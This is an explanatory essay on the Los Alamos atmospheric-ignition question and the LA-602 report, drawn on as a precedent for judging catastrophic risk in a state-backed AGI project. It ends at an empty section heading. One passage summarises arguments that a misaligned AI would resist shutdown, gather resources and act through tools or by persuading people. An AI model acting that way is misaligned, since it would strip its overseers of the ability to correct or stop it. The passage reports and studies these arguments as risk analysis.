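# The Los Alamos atmospheric-ignition assessment and what it suggests about catastrophic-risk judgment in a state-backed AGI project

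## What did the scientists fear, and why does the case come up about AGI?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In the summer of 1942, before it had a laboratory for designing bombs, a small group of theoretical physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out whether such a weapon was possible. The explosion would be hotter than anything people had ever made, and one of the physicists, Edward Teller, asked whether it could start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread through the whole atmosphere and end life on Earth.

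The physicists concluded that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. On 16 July 1945 they set off a bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test, and the air did not ignite. A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out the argument in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which historians usually cite as LA-602.

The feared event, usually called atmospheric ignition, would have been a fusion reaction, in which atomic nuclei change. The name is slightly misleading because ordinary burning is a chemical reaction, in which atoms of fuel join with oxygen and their nuclei stay the same.

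The episode now comes up often in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Some of the people building AI say it could cause a global catastrophe, and the bomb is the best-known earlier case of scientists asking whether their own project might cause one.

### Fission, fusion and the electrical barrier

An atom has a tiny nucleus of positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, but atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and physicists call these variants isotopes. Uranium-235, for example, has 92 protons and 143 neutrons, while the much more common uranium-238 has three more neutrons. When nuclei break up or join, the products can weigh slightly less than what went in. The missing mass is released as energy, in the amount given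 by Einstein's equation E = mc².

Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a short official history, traces its discovery to Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin, who found in December 1938 that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons struck them. A splitting nucleus also releases about two neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Whether the reaction sustains itself depends on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below one, runs steadily if k is exactly one, as in a reactor, and grows if k is above one. If k is two, one fission leads to two, then four, then eight, and after eighty doublings to about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, those eighty doublings take about a millionth of a second.

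This chain reaction cannot spread through the air, because air contains almost no uranium and the reaction stops once the bomb has blown itself apart. Teller worried that the heat left behind by the bomb might start fusion.

In fusion, the process that powers the sun, two light nuclei join or rearrange themselves and release energy. The physicists of 1942 called such reactions "thermonuclear"; *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion* (Chadwick and Reed, 2024) traces the word "fusion" to about 1950. All nuclei carry positive charge, so they repel each other, more and more strongly as they come closer. The attraction between nuclear particles exceeds this repulsion only at extremely short range. The repulsion that two nuclei must overcome is called the Coulomb barrier. Physicists already knew it from the laboratory. Gosling notes that in the accelerators of the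 early 1930s, even high-speed protons hit a nucleus squarely only about once in a million tries. Fission needs no heat to get started because neutrons have no charge and so meet no barrier.

Fusion needs heat because temperature measures how fast particles move, and only fast nuclei get close enough to react. Quantum mechanics occasionally lets a pair react with less energy than it would take to overcome their electrical repulsion, but the odds drop steeply as the nuclei slow down or their charges rise. The easiest fuels are therefore deuterium and tritium, heavy isotopes of hydrogen with one proton each. Even these have to reach many millions of degrees, according to the University of Oregon's *Nuclear Fusion*.

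Heat keeps this kind of fusion reaction going, which is the one way it resembles a fire. The products fly off at high speed and heat the neighbouring nuclei they hit, which react in turn if they become hot enough. Meanwhile, the hot gas loses energy, mostly as radiation from its electrons. The reaction could spread from one patch of air to the next if the first patch produced energy faster than it lost it. Otherwise, the air would cool and the reaction would stop. To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would therefore have to heat enough air for nuclei to react, and that air would then have to keep producing energy faster than it lost it. LA-602 essentially compares the two rates.

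### Why nitrogen and water were the suspects

Nitrogen makes up nearly four fifths of the air, so any reaction that spread through the atmosphere would almost certainly have to run on it. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that the nuclei of ordinary nitrogen (nitrogen-14) break up more easily than those of oxygen-16, the main isotope of the next most common gas. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, their protons and neutrons regroup into one heavy and one light fragment. The pairing that releases the most energy is magnesium and helium, at up to 17.7 million electronvolts. Burning one atom of carbon yields about four electronvolts, so the reaction Teller had in mind would release millions of times more energy per atom than a coal fire.

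The electrical repulsion between nitrogen nuclei made ignition less likely. Each nucleus has seven protons, so at any given distance two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei do. A hydrogen nucleus and a nitrogen nucleus repel each other only seven times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei, so they could react at lower speeds. The scientists therefore saw hydrogen as a possible danger too. Dry air contains hardly any hydrogen, but water vapour does contain it, and an explosion over the sea would raise clouds of steam.

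In 1942 nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists had to reason from theory and from what they knew about other nuclei. Hans Bethe, another member of the Berkeley group, estimated that a chain reaction in the air was very unlikely, but Wiescher and Langanke point out that he had no experimental figures for the reaction.

### The people and the chain of command

The fear grew out of a suggestion Enrico Fermi made to Teller in the autumn of 1941, that a fission bomb might be hot enough to set off fusion in a mass of deuterium. The idea eventually led to the hydrogen bomb. Chadwick and Reed report that Teller doubted it at first and later became consumed by it. He brought it to Berkeley the following summer. The group's official business there was the fission bomb, but Robert Serber, a theorist who worked closely with the group's leader, had that theory well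 in hand. Seidel (1992), in *The Berkeley summer study*, quotes Serber's memory of the mood: "well, that's all settled, let's talk about something interesting". The group turned to Teller's "superbomb", and asking whether a fission bomb could ignite deuterium led naturally to asking what else it could ignite.

Four of the physicists matter most for what follows.

- Edward Teller, a Hungarian refugee, raised the alarm, and was also the most persistent advocate of a fusion bomb.
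- Hans Bethe, a refugee from Germany, had worked out before the war how stars produce their energy, for which he later received a Nobel Prize. He knew as much about fusion as anyone alive, and he was the first to answer Teller.
- Emil Konopinski is the first-named author of LA-602. Wiescher and Langanke call him Teller's graduate student, but "younger colleague", the description in Chadwick and Reed, looks closer to the truth. They place him at the University of Michigan in the 1930s, and Bethe, in an interview for Web of Stories, remembered him as "my old collaborator".
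- Enrico Fermi, who had left Italy before the war, led the team that achieved the first self-sustaining fission chain reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theorist at the University of California, had brought the Berkeley group together at the request of Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who ran the project's work on chain reactions and bomb theory from the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago. Compton answered to Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office and reported to President Roosevelt. Bush worked closely with James Conant, the president of Harvard, and both sat on the Top Policy Group, which decided broad questions about uranium. Gosling writes that the other members were the vice president, the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff. On paper, a warning from Berkeley would go from Oppenheimer to Compton,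 then to Bush and Conant, and from them to the White House.

Meanwhile, the army's Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, and on 17 September it put Leslie Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the entire effort. Groves and Oppenheimer chose a remote mesa in New Mexico for a new laboratory, Los Alamos, which opened in the spring of 1943 with Oppenheimer as director and Bethe as head of its theoretical division. Teller, Konopinski and eventually Fermi all worked there. By the end of the war, Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion. Many of their workers learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

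### AGI, alignment and loss of control

People in the field define AGI differently. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, instead uses the phrase "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do whatever a person working remotely can do through a computer. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people in nearly every domain.

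Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control is the outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues that a failure of alignment could lead to loss of control. He claims that a machine could far surpass people in the abilities needed to take over the world, because evolution is unlikely to have reached the ceiling of intelligence and thinking is a kind of information processing that does not require a brain. He adds that such a machine may arrive fairly soon, though he considers this much more open to debate. Unless its makers succeed at alignment, its goals may differ from theirs. A capable system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both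 help it achieve that goal, so people who tried to switch it off would be in its way.

Häggström argues that an AI without a body could still act in the world, because developers already give AI systems tools for acting on the internet, and a persuasive system could get people to act for it. He is answering the common objection that such an AI can only produce text.

### Why people compare the two

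AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* lists five cases: the atomic bomb, gene-splicing in the 1970s, a particle collider in 1999, radio messages to extraterrestrials, and AI. In the bomb and AI cases, the alarm came from people doing the work. Teller and his colleagues were trying to build the bomb whose effects they feared, and some of the experts who now warn of human extinction work, or used to work, at the companies developing the most advanced AI. AI Impacts collected estimates of the odds ranging from roughly 1%, from two researchers who call themselves AI optimists, to 10–20%, from the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, to near certainty, from the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

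Both groups also worried about rivals. Refugee physicists, including Teller, pressed the American government to act because they feared Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Gosling concludes that the Germans were little nearer to one at the end of the war than at the beginning, but the Allies did not find this out until 1944. AI companies worry about other companies, and governments about other governments. In either setting, someone who proposes to stop and check has to answer the objection that a less careful competitor will carry on.

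The physicists also would have had no second attempt. Engineers normally learn how something fails by letting it fail on a small scale. If the air had ignited, AI Impacts observes, nobody would have survived to record the result, so the physicists had to settle the question by calculation. People who fear losing control of AGI expect the same difficulty if a system is already beyond correction when its makers discover the mistake.

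The resemblance is even closer for a state-backed AGI project, meaning a project that one or more governments direct or mainly fund. The Manhattan Project would be an obvious model for it. There, a small number of scientists and officials judged a risk to everyone on Earth, and the public did not learn of it until years later.

Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from what those few people did. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety campaigner, thinks they set a good example because they checked first. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he urges AI companies to do the same before they release all-powerful systems. He wants each company to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, defined in remarks reported by PC Gamer as "the probability that we will lose control over it". Häggström thinks the physicists gambled with everyone's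 lives. He accepts that the air could never have ignited, but objects that the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead. As evidence, he cites the last sentence of LA-602, which calls further work "highly desirable", although that sentence dates from a year after the test.

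## What happened between the first alarm and the Trinity test?

The best-known scenes in the ignition story come from people who described them years later, almost fifty years later in Bethe's case. Documents from the time are fewer and drier, and no public one seems to set out the wartime calculation. The order of events is still fairly clear, and when the accounts conflict, the documents usually show which is right.

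### The question at Berkeley

*Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official two-volume record of Los Alamos, dates the Berkeley conference to late June 1942 and lists nine participants, including Oppenheimer, Bethe, Teller, Konopinski and Serber. David Hawkins wrote the volume on the war years in 1946, with help from many of the laboratory's staff. He writes that the group discussed Teller's superbomb, shock waves and the damage a bomb would do. He does not mention atmospheric ignition until later in the chapter.

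Bethe gave the fullest account of what Teller said in a 1991 interview, which Horgan transcribes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe remembered Teller coming into the office one day and asking what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb went off in it. Teller reasoned that the heat he was counting on to ignite deuterium might also make nitrogen nuclei collide and turn into oxygen and carbon. The idea "caused great excitement", Bethe said. Oppenheimer called it a terrible possibility and went to tell Compton, while Bethe began working out whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other.

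Bethe found it "just incredibly unlikely". He was blunter in an earlier interview, from 1982, which the science writer Philip Ball quotes in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*: "I didn't believe it from the first minute." Bethe also said then that he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's account, Bethe went away, came back an hour later and said "rubbish", but the words are a paraphrase by John Lestone, a scientist who works there now.

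Neither Horgan nor Nautilus reports which assumptions Bethe rejected. A contributor to the Straight Dope message board thread *How did Edward Teller miss his prediction by such a wide margin?* thinks Teller set the temperature needed for fusion too low and underestimated how much energy would be lost by radiation, but doubts that any definite evidence of Teller's detailed argument exists. Still, the guess is plausible, because the whole group was too optimistic about fusion that summer. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 they thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite, but later found it very difficult. If they made the same kind of mistake about nitrogen, they were overestimating the danger.

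Bethe's two interviews agree on the essentials, and he seems a good witness to his own calculation. He is less reliable on dates and on what other people thought. He guessed that Compton first discussed ignition publicly in 1947 or 1948, but the interview he had in mind appeared in 1959. He said only that he thought Teller was quickly convinced, and that Oppenheimer was too after returning from seeing Compton. He was also tired of the story, and agreed to talk to Horgan partly because he hoped to kill it "once more".

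A letter that Oppenheimer wrote to John Manley, a physicist in Chicago, on 25 July 1942 gives a rough idea of the timing. In the part that Chadwick and Reed print, Oppenheimer asks for a "secret squared" experiment to measure the cross sections of tritium with deuterium and with lithium, meaning how likely the nuclei are to react when they meet. The group was therefore already working intensively on fusion by late July. The printed part does not mention nitrogen, perhaps because Teller had not yet asked his question, because Bethe had already answered it, or because nobody knew how to measure the nitrogen reaction.

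### Oppenheimer's journey to Compton

Compton described Oppenheimer's visit in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. As Nautilus retells it, Oppenheimer telephoned Compton, who was on holiday at a lakeside house in Michigan, and took the train to see him. Compton drove him to the lake, where they could talk in secret. Oppenheimer explained that a fission bomb might start a fusion reaction in the hydrogen of the oceans or the nitrogen of the air.

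According to Nautilus, Oppenheimer left Los Alamos for the visit in July 1943. Wiescher and Langanke, who also draw on Compton's memoir, write that he left from Berkeley in the summer of 1942.

The earlier date is almost certainly right. Bethe remembered the question and the journey as parts of the same Berkeley summer. In 1942 Oppenheimer also worked under Compton's laboratory, so Compton was the obvious man to tell. A year later Oppenheimer was running Los Alamos and, as Hawkins and colleagues explain, was responsible to Groves, whose technical adviser was Conant, so Compton would have been an odd choice. Nautilus itself finds it strange that, in Compton's account, Oppenheimer seems to present the idea of fusion as news. That is less strange if the meeting took place in 1942, when the idea of a fusion bomb probably was news to Compton. By July 1943 Compton had known about it for most of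 a year.

A letter Compton sent to Conant on 18 September 1942 proves that he had known. Chadwick and Reed reproduce it, and report that Compton called the hydrogen bomb "Oppenheimer's new result" and wrote with awe about its power. They think the awe probably came from his conversation with Oppenheimer about the air, but they do not quote any passage in which Compton mentions ignition. Compton did want a second opinion on the Berkeley results from Fermi, Eugene Wigner and Samuel Allison, physicists he trusted and thought more "practical" than the Berkeley theorists. Fermi and Wigner were foreign-born, so he had to argue for letting them see the results. Bush and Conant refused at first, then agreed.

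Oppenheimer's "Memorandum on Nuclear Reactions" of 20 August 1942, which summed up the Berkeley meeting for his superiors, may be an even better source, but the government still keeps it classified. Chadwick and Reed describe it as surprisingly optimistic about the hydrogen bomb but do not say whether Oppenheimer discussed atmospheric ignition in it.

Accounts differ on what the two men decided at the lake. Wiescher and Langanke write that they saw a need for further experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite. In Nautilus's version, they decided to continue because they feared a German bomb, and to try to quantify the risk as they went. Hot Air's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), a popular retelling, has Compton saying that all work should stop if there was even the slightest chance of ignition. That account comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's write-up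 of an interview with Compton, published in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. Her article is also the source of the much-quoted odds of three in a million. Nautilus notes that many of her quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place.

The physicists kept working on the bomb and relied on calculation. Nobody ran the experiments before the test.

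### Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945

In March 1943, while Los Alamos was still being built, Oppenheimer wrote a list of questions on the back of a letter from his private trust officer. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) reproduces the list. One entry begins, "What are the chances of initiating thermonuclear reactions? What would this do?" This could refer to igniting the atmosphere, but in the same entry Oppenheimer also asked about problems of development and how long the work would take, which sounds more like planning for a hydrogen bomb.

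Konopinski and Teller reportedly wrote a paper on ignition that year. Historians cite it as LA-001, but they know it from references to it, and no copy seems to be public. Somebody may have confused its number with LA-1, the number of the *Los Alamos Primer*, which contains the notes of Serber's introductory lectures of April 1943.

Bethe's memory only partly confirms this. He told Horgan that Teller put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos, and that Konopinski and a colleague wrote "one or two very good papers" showing in detail why the air could not ignite. The colleague's name is inaudible on the recording. If it was Marvin, Bethe was probably thinking of LA-602, which dates from after the war. If he meant two papers, the other could well be the missing report. He was firm, though, that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test.

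There is weak evidence that the question came up again, from an anonymous contributor's summary of other people's books in a Straight Dope thread. The contributor reports a claim by Peter Goodchild, a biographer of both Oppenheimer and Teller, that Oppenheimer had Teller recheck Bethe's analysis early in 1945. The contributor suspects that Goodchild got this story from Teller, who in later life maintained that even he had never taken the danger seriously. The contributor also cites the memoirs of Maurice Wilkins, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on DNA. Wilkins came to Berkeley in February 1944 to help separate isotopes, and heard a "distinguished German woman scientist" give a talk on the possibility of ignition.

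### The night before and the flash

By July 1945, most of the worry at Los Alamos was that the bomb would be a dud. The Trinity bomb used ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, and nobody had tried the method at full scale with plutonium inside. Carr describes how nervous people were. Norman Ramsey, a physicist on the project, supposedly bet that the yield would be zero. A trial of the explosives two days before the test gave discouraging first results, and George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives division, offered to bet Oppenheimer a month's salary against ten dollars that his part would work. Michael Bess writes in the introduction to *Planet in Peril* that the scientists' guesses at the yield ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT.

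Hours before the test, Fermi offered his colleagues a different bet, on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. According to Bess, he also wondered aloud whether it would burn only New Mexico or the whole planet. The bet was plainly a joke, since nobody could have collected if the world had ended. Bethe thought that Fermi was trying to relieve the tension, and that a few people may have accepted the bet.

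Bess takes the wording of the bet from Bethe's interview, so their two accounts count as one source. Groves is an independent witness, and Carr quotes him admitting that the talk annoyed him at first but that he later decided it had helped "to smooth down the frayed nerves" at the base camp.

Conant reacted more seriously the next morning. By his own account, he had expected a quick, bright flash, but white light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds. His first thought was that "something had gone wrong" and that the air had ignited. He added that people had joked about this a few minutes earlier, which further supports the story of the bets.

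Bess places Conant in a bunker near the bomb. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos who worked from the original records, is probably right to place him at the base camp with Groves and Bush, almost ten miles from the bomb. Observers there had orders to lie on the ground facing south, away from the bomb, until the flash had lit up the mountains. Someone who obeyed would have seen a white sky before the fireball, much as Conant described.

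He was one of the project's most senior overseers, and atmospheric ignition was the first explanation that came to him, three years after Bethe thought he had settled the question. His fright lasted a moment and does not mean that he had expected a disaster. Bethe told Horgan that he did not think about the air igniting that morning. He was worried that the initiator, a component he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. Teller watched from a hill 20 miles from the bomb, where he and several colleagues had put on suntan lotion.

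### What Teller told Fermi

On 31 October 1945, three and a half months after the Trinity test, Teller wrote to Fermi about the hydrogen bomb and answered likely objections, including that it might ignite the atmosphere. He wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility of such an event", because a hydrogen bomb would not concentrate energy any more than a fission bomb did. He thought the risk had been greater at Trinity, "because our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts".

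Extrapolation here means reasoning from reactions that physicists had measured to ones they had not. Teller was conceding that the gap between the two was large in July 1945. He wrote this to a man who had been there, and no other participant seems to have said so in writing so soon after the test.

Teller's motives call for some caution, because he wanted to build the hydrogen bomb and a larger risk in the past made the future one look smaller. It is also hard to see what had shortened the extrapolation so much in three months, since nobody had measured the nitrogen reaction in that time. Three bombs had gone off in the air without igniting it, which was reassuring about bombs of that size but was little evidence about much larger ones. Teller was also much less confident in 1946 than in his letter. In LA-602, he and his co-authors conceded "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations"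 and left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some way they had not analysed.

In his letter to Fermi, Teller mentions "our conclusions", which they had relied on at the test, so they had almost certainly reached some conclusions before then.

### Two mistakes about the dates

Some popular accounts date LA-602 to before the Trinity test. Hot Air, for instance, says Teller and Konopinski announced their findings under the report's title six months before Trinity. All the better evidence dates the report to 1946. Wiescher and Langanke place it in the year after the test. A notice from the Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, about a discussion of the paper gives April 1946, while other citations give 14 August, and one online archive files its scan under 23 August. August looks more likely because the citations for it name a day, though the authors may have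 finished a draft in April and issued it in the summer. Either way, the report came too late to inform the decision to test.

Hot Air's error may be an innocent one, made because somebody heard of earlier work and gave it the title of LA-602, the only report that anyone could read. Hot Air names the two people reported to have written the missing 1943 paper and leaves out Marvin. Its date, six months before Trinity, is about when Teller is supposed to have gone over the problem again. The government declassified LA-602 in 1973 according to Nautilus, or in 1979 according to Wiescher and Langanke.

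It is unclear why the three men wrote the argument out in 1946. The navy and army were preparing to explode bombs at Bikini Atoll that summer, one of them under water, and the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman had written to Bethe, worried that the sea might ignite. The laboratory forwarded Bridgman's concerns to Groves on 13 March. Two days later the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an article by Bethe called "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?". The timing would fit a request for a full written answer, but no known document links the 1946 write-up to these concerns.

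Jason Matheny makes the opposite mistake in a passage on a web page of CSET, the policy research centre at Georgetown University that he directed at the time. He urges people to assess the risks of new technologies beforehand and uses Trinity as the warning. Matheny writes that physicists did not do the calculations showing ignition to be impossible until after the test. He adds that, "by one account", Fermi had put the probability of ignition as high as 10%.

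The first claim is right about LA-602 but wrong about the calculations. Bethe described doing a calculation in 1942, and Teller's letter implies that he and his colleagues had reached conclusions before the test. Carr also writes that Bethe and later Konopinski had ruled ignition out. Hawkins and colleagues provide weaker evidence. Nautilus quotes Hawkins as writing that "science and common sense" had assured that igniting the air was impossible, and the passage is in a chapter that covers events only up to the spring of 1943. But Hawkins was writing in 1946 and may have read a later result back into the earlier period.

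Matheny is partly right, because nobody outside the archives can inspect a full argument from before the test. LA-602 probably resembles the wartime reasoning, but we can only guess how closely.

The 10% estimate deserves much less weight. Matheny does not name the account it comes from, and it conflicts with Bethe's recollection that Fermi "of course, didn't believe that this was possible". Bethe was recalling a dead friend's view 46 years after the test, so his account does not settle what Fermi thought. It is still better evidence than an unsourced estimate, which may be only the story of the joking bets retold as if it were serious.

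### What the physicists knew on 16 July 1945

The Los Alamos physicists had a theoretical argument but, as in 1942, no measurement of the nitrogen reaction. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that nobody could therefore call ignition impossible. Bethe would have disagreed. He thought the electrical repulsion between the nuclei, which physicists understood very well, settled the matter.

Wartime laboratories did measure other fusion reactions, involving possible fuels for a hydrogen bomb. Chadwick and Reed report that a team at Purdue University measured the reaction between deuterium and tritium in 1943, and that Los Alamos worked on lithium from 1944. Nobody measured the nitrogen reaction until the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator for such work, so physicists in 1945 may not have had the means to measure it.

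They were also unsure how powerful the bomb would be, and guesses in the betting pool on its yield varied widely. The first measurement after the test, about 18,000 tons of TNT, was more than many people had expected. Carr gives the official figure as 21,000 tons, and his colleagues' latest estimate is nearer 25,000. Both figures are within the range of the pool's guesses.

People's confidence that the atmosphere would not ignite depended partly on whether they had seen the calculation. Bethe had done it and told Horgan that he was completely certain. According to Bethe, Compton, whom Oppenheimer had crossed the country to warn, never saw that calculation or Konopinski's better version. Bethe thought this was why the idea was still "spooking in his mind" when Compton talked about it after the war.

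## How does LA-602 argue that air cannot burn?

In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller tried to show that air at any temperature would lose energy faster than nitrogen fusion could supply it. They also calculated how much air a bomb would have to heat before a reaction could spread, and found that the bombs of the time fell short by an enormous margin. The energy-loss argument applies to bombs of any size, while the second argument gives less assurance about much larger bombs but depends less on guesses about nitrogen.

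### A policy of exaggeration

The three men knew they were missing important facts, above all how readily two nitrogen nuclei react. They dealt with this by "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". Whenever they were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that made ignition easier. They also left out several effects that would probably have made it harder, because they were unsure how large those effects were.

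If air would not burn even under these assumptions, real air should be further from burning. This argument works only if every doubtful assumption overstates the danger, so most of what follows examines whether they do.

### How much energy could nitrogen supply?

Two nitrogen-14 nuclei can also form pairs other than magnesium and helium, such as aluminium and a proton or oxygen and carbon, or merge completely into silicon. A complete merger releases the most energy, but it is rare, and its energy leaves as gamma rays, which would escape the hot air without heating it. LA-602 therefore assumes that every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy from making magnesium and helium, although many would release less.

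LA-602 then estimated the cross section, which physicists express as a target area in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Because there was no measurement for nitrogen, it treated the nuclei as solid balls that react every time they touch, which gives about 2 barns. This was another exaggeration, because nuclei that touch can bounce apart unchanged.

Two nitrogen nuclei need roughly 9 MeV of energy between them to overcome the Coulomb barrier. Below that, they can react only by quantum tunnelling, which becomes less likely as the energy drops. LA-602 does the calculation both with and without the barrier. One version keeps the cross section at 2 barns for all energies, as if nitrogen nuclei had no electric charge. The other uses 2 barns above the barrier and reduces the figure below it using the physicist George Gamow's formula for tunnelling.

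The energy gain for each nitrogen nucleus is then

gain per second = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV.

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, σ is the cross section, and v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds in the gas, and the factor of ½ is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. Wiescher and Langanke trace the method to Gamow and Teller's 1938 work on how fast nuclei react inside stars.

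Physicists often give temperatures as energies. One electronvolt corresponds to about 11,600 kelvin, so 10 MeV, the temperature that matters most in LA-602, is about 116 billion kelvin. In an early *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, reissued after his death, Bethe (2020) puts the centres of ordinary stars at about 20 million degrees, so air at 10 MeV would be nearly 6,000 times hotter.

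At that temperature, two nitrogen nuclei typically approach each other at about 19,000 kilometres a second. With a cross section of 2 barns, the formula gives an energy gain of about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus. At a temperature of 10 MeV, a nucleus has about 15 MeV of kinetic energy. The gain would double that in about eleven microseconds if no energy escaped, so whether air can burn depends on how quickly energy escapes.

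### Where would the energy go?

In air this hot, the electrons have separated from their nuclei. A fast helium nucleus from a fusion reaction passes its energy mainly to other nuclei, because particles of similar mass exchange energy well in collisions. An electron is about 26,000 times lighter than a nitrogen nucleus and picks up much less energy from each collision. LA-602 therefore assumes that all the energy heats the nuclei first and only then leaks to the electrons. This assumption is cautious because any energy that went straight to the electrons would escape sooner.

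The electrons lose energy by bremsstrahlung. When an electron passes close to a nucleus, the nucleus's charge bends its path, and the electron gives off an X-ray. The hot air is transparent to most of these X-rays, so they carry their energy away. The electrons stay much cooler than the nuclei, at a temperature where they radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it. When the nuclei are at 10 MeV, the electrons are well below 1 MeV. LA-602 calculates this balance for a range of temperatures to find the rate at which the air loses energy.

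One objection is that a real fireball is not transparent. If the radiation cannot get out, the main loss in LA-602 seems to disappear. Wiescher and Langanke print a photograph of the Trinity fireball 16 milliseconds after the explosion and explain that it was still opaque enough to hold in its heat. Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), an article based on an interview with Wiescher, describes the first few milliseconds as the most likely time for ignition, for the same reason.

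LA-602 deals with trapped radiation in a single sentence of its introduction. The radiation fills the space between the nuclei, which can hold a huge amount of it at high temperatures because the energy of trapped radiation rises with the fourth power of the temperature. By a rough calculation, fusing every nitrogen nucleus in a cubic metre of air, at 17.7 MeV per reaction, would release about 6 × 10¹³ joules. Spread evenly through that cubic metre as radiation, this energy would produce a temperature of only about 17 million kelvin. Filling the same space with radiation at a temperature of 10 MeV would take more than 10¹⁵ times as much energy.

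So air that burned completely inside a perfect mirror would end up about as hot as the centre of a star, and nitrogen nuclei hardly ever fuse with each other at that temperature. This seems to be one of the strongest steps in LA-602, though the paper spends little time on it. The argument doesn't require the unknown cross section, only the energy of each reaction, the density of air and the laws of heat radiation, all of which physicists knew well in 1946. The argument does not cover the brief period before the radiation builds up, when the nuclei can be much hotter than their surroundings. For that period, LA-602 had to compare the rates of energy gain and loss.

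### Why does the safety factor fall to 1.6?

LA-602 defines a "safety factor" as the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. LA-602 finds that the factor stays above 1 at every temperature but falls quickly as the air gets hotter, to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. The abstract calls this fall the only "disquieting feature" of the result.

Wiescher and Langanke reproduce LA-602's graph of the two versions of the gain, and the loss by radiation, against temperature. When repulsion is included, the gain is tiny in cooler air. It climbs steeply as more of the nuclei become fast enough to touch, then levels off once most of them are, because the cross section cannot go above 2 barns. The loss doesn't depend on overcoming repulsion, so it is already large at low temperatures and rises much more gently. The gap between them narrows as the gain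 climbs.

The figure of 1.6 therefore applies to air in which electrical repulsion, the main obstacle to fusion, has almost no effect, and is not the margin by which the Trinity test avoided disaster. The temperature inside a fission bomb peaks at roughly 0.01 MeV, or 116 million kelvin, and the air outside is much cooler. Even at 0.01 MeV, the standard tunnelling formula gives a fusion rate between nitrogen nuclei more than sixty powers of ten lower than the rate without repulsion.

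Hawkins gives another value in his history of Los Alamos, where he writes that at 3 MeV the reaction failed to sustain itself by a factor of 60. He dates this result to the early part of the project and describes the same approach as LA-602, with nitrogen as the most likely fuel, the most energetic reaction and the highest cross section that theory allowed. The two figures may come from different versions of the calculation, so they need not fit on one curve. But if Hawkins is right about the date, the physicists had the main structure of LA-602's argument before the test.

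For the air to burn at 10 MeV, the cross section would have to exceed about 3.2 barns, because gain is proportional to the cross section and the safety factor at that energy is 1.6. The nuclei would have to react at distances about a quarter greater than LA-602 assumes.

Some nuclei react over areas far larger than themselves. Slow neutrons, for example, can have cross sections of thousands of barns, because a slow particle behaves like a wave spread over a region much wider than a nucleus. Nitrogen nuclei at 10 MeV are so heavy and fast that their wavelength is shorter than the distance at which they touch, so treating them as solid balls is reasonable and probably overestimates their cross section. LA-602 relied on theory for this in 1946, but measurements in the 1950s, discussed in the next section, did produce lower cross sections.

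An error in the loss would matter just as much, since the margin would again vanish if the calculated loss were 1.6 times too high. The calculation rested on good theory, as Bethe and Walter Heitler had worked out in 1934 how fast electrons produce bremsstrahlung. But the loss also depends on how hot the electrons become, which depends on how quickly the nuclei heat them. It is harder to see how the policy of exaggeration protects this part of the calculation. Picking a large cross section is an obvious way to make nitrogen look more dangerous, but a chain of estimates about electrons has to be roughly right, and a margin of 1.6 leaves little room for mistakes.

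LA-602 seems to acknowledge this. In discussing the narrow margin, it calls better measurements of the nitrogen reaction desirable, even though it describes temperatures near 10 MeV as hardly attainable.

### How much air would a bomb have to heat?

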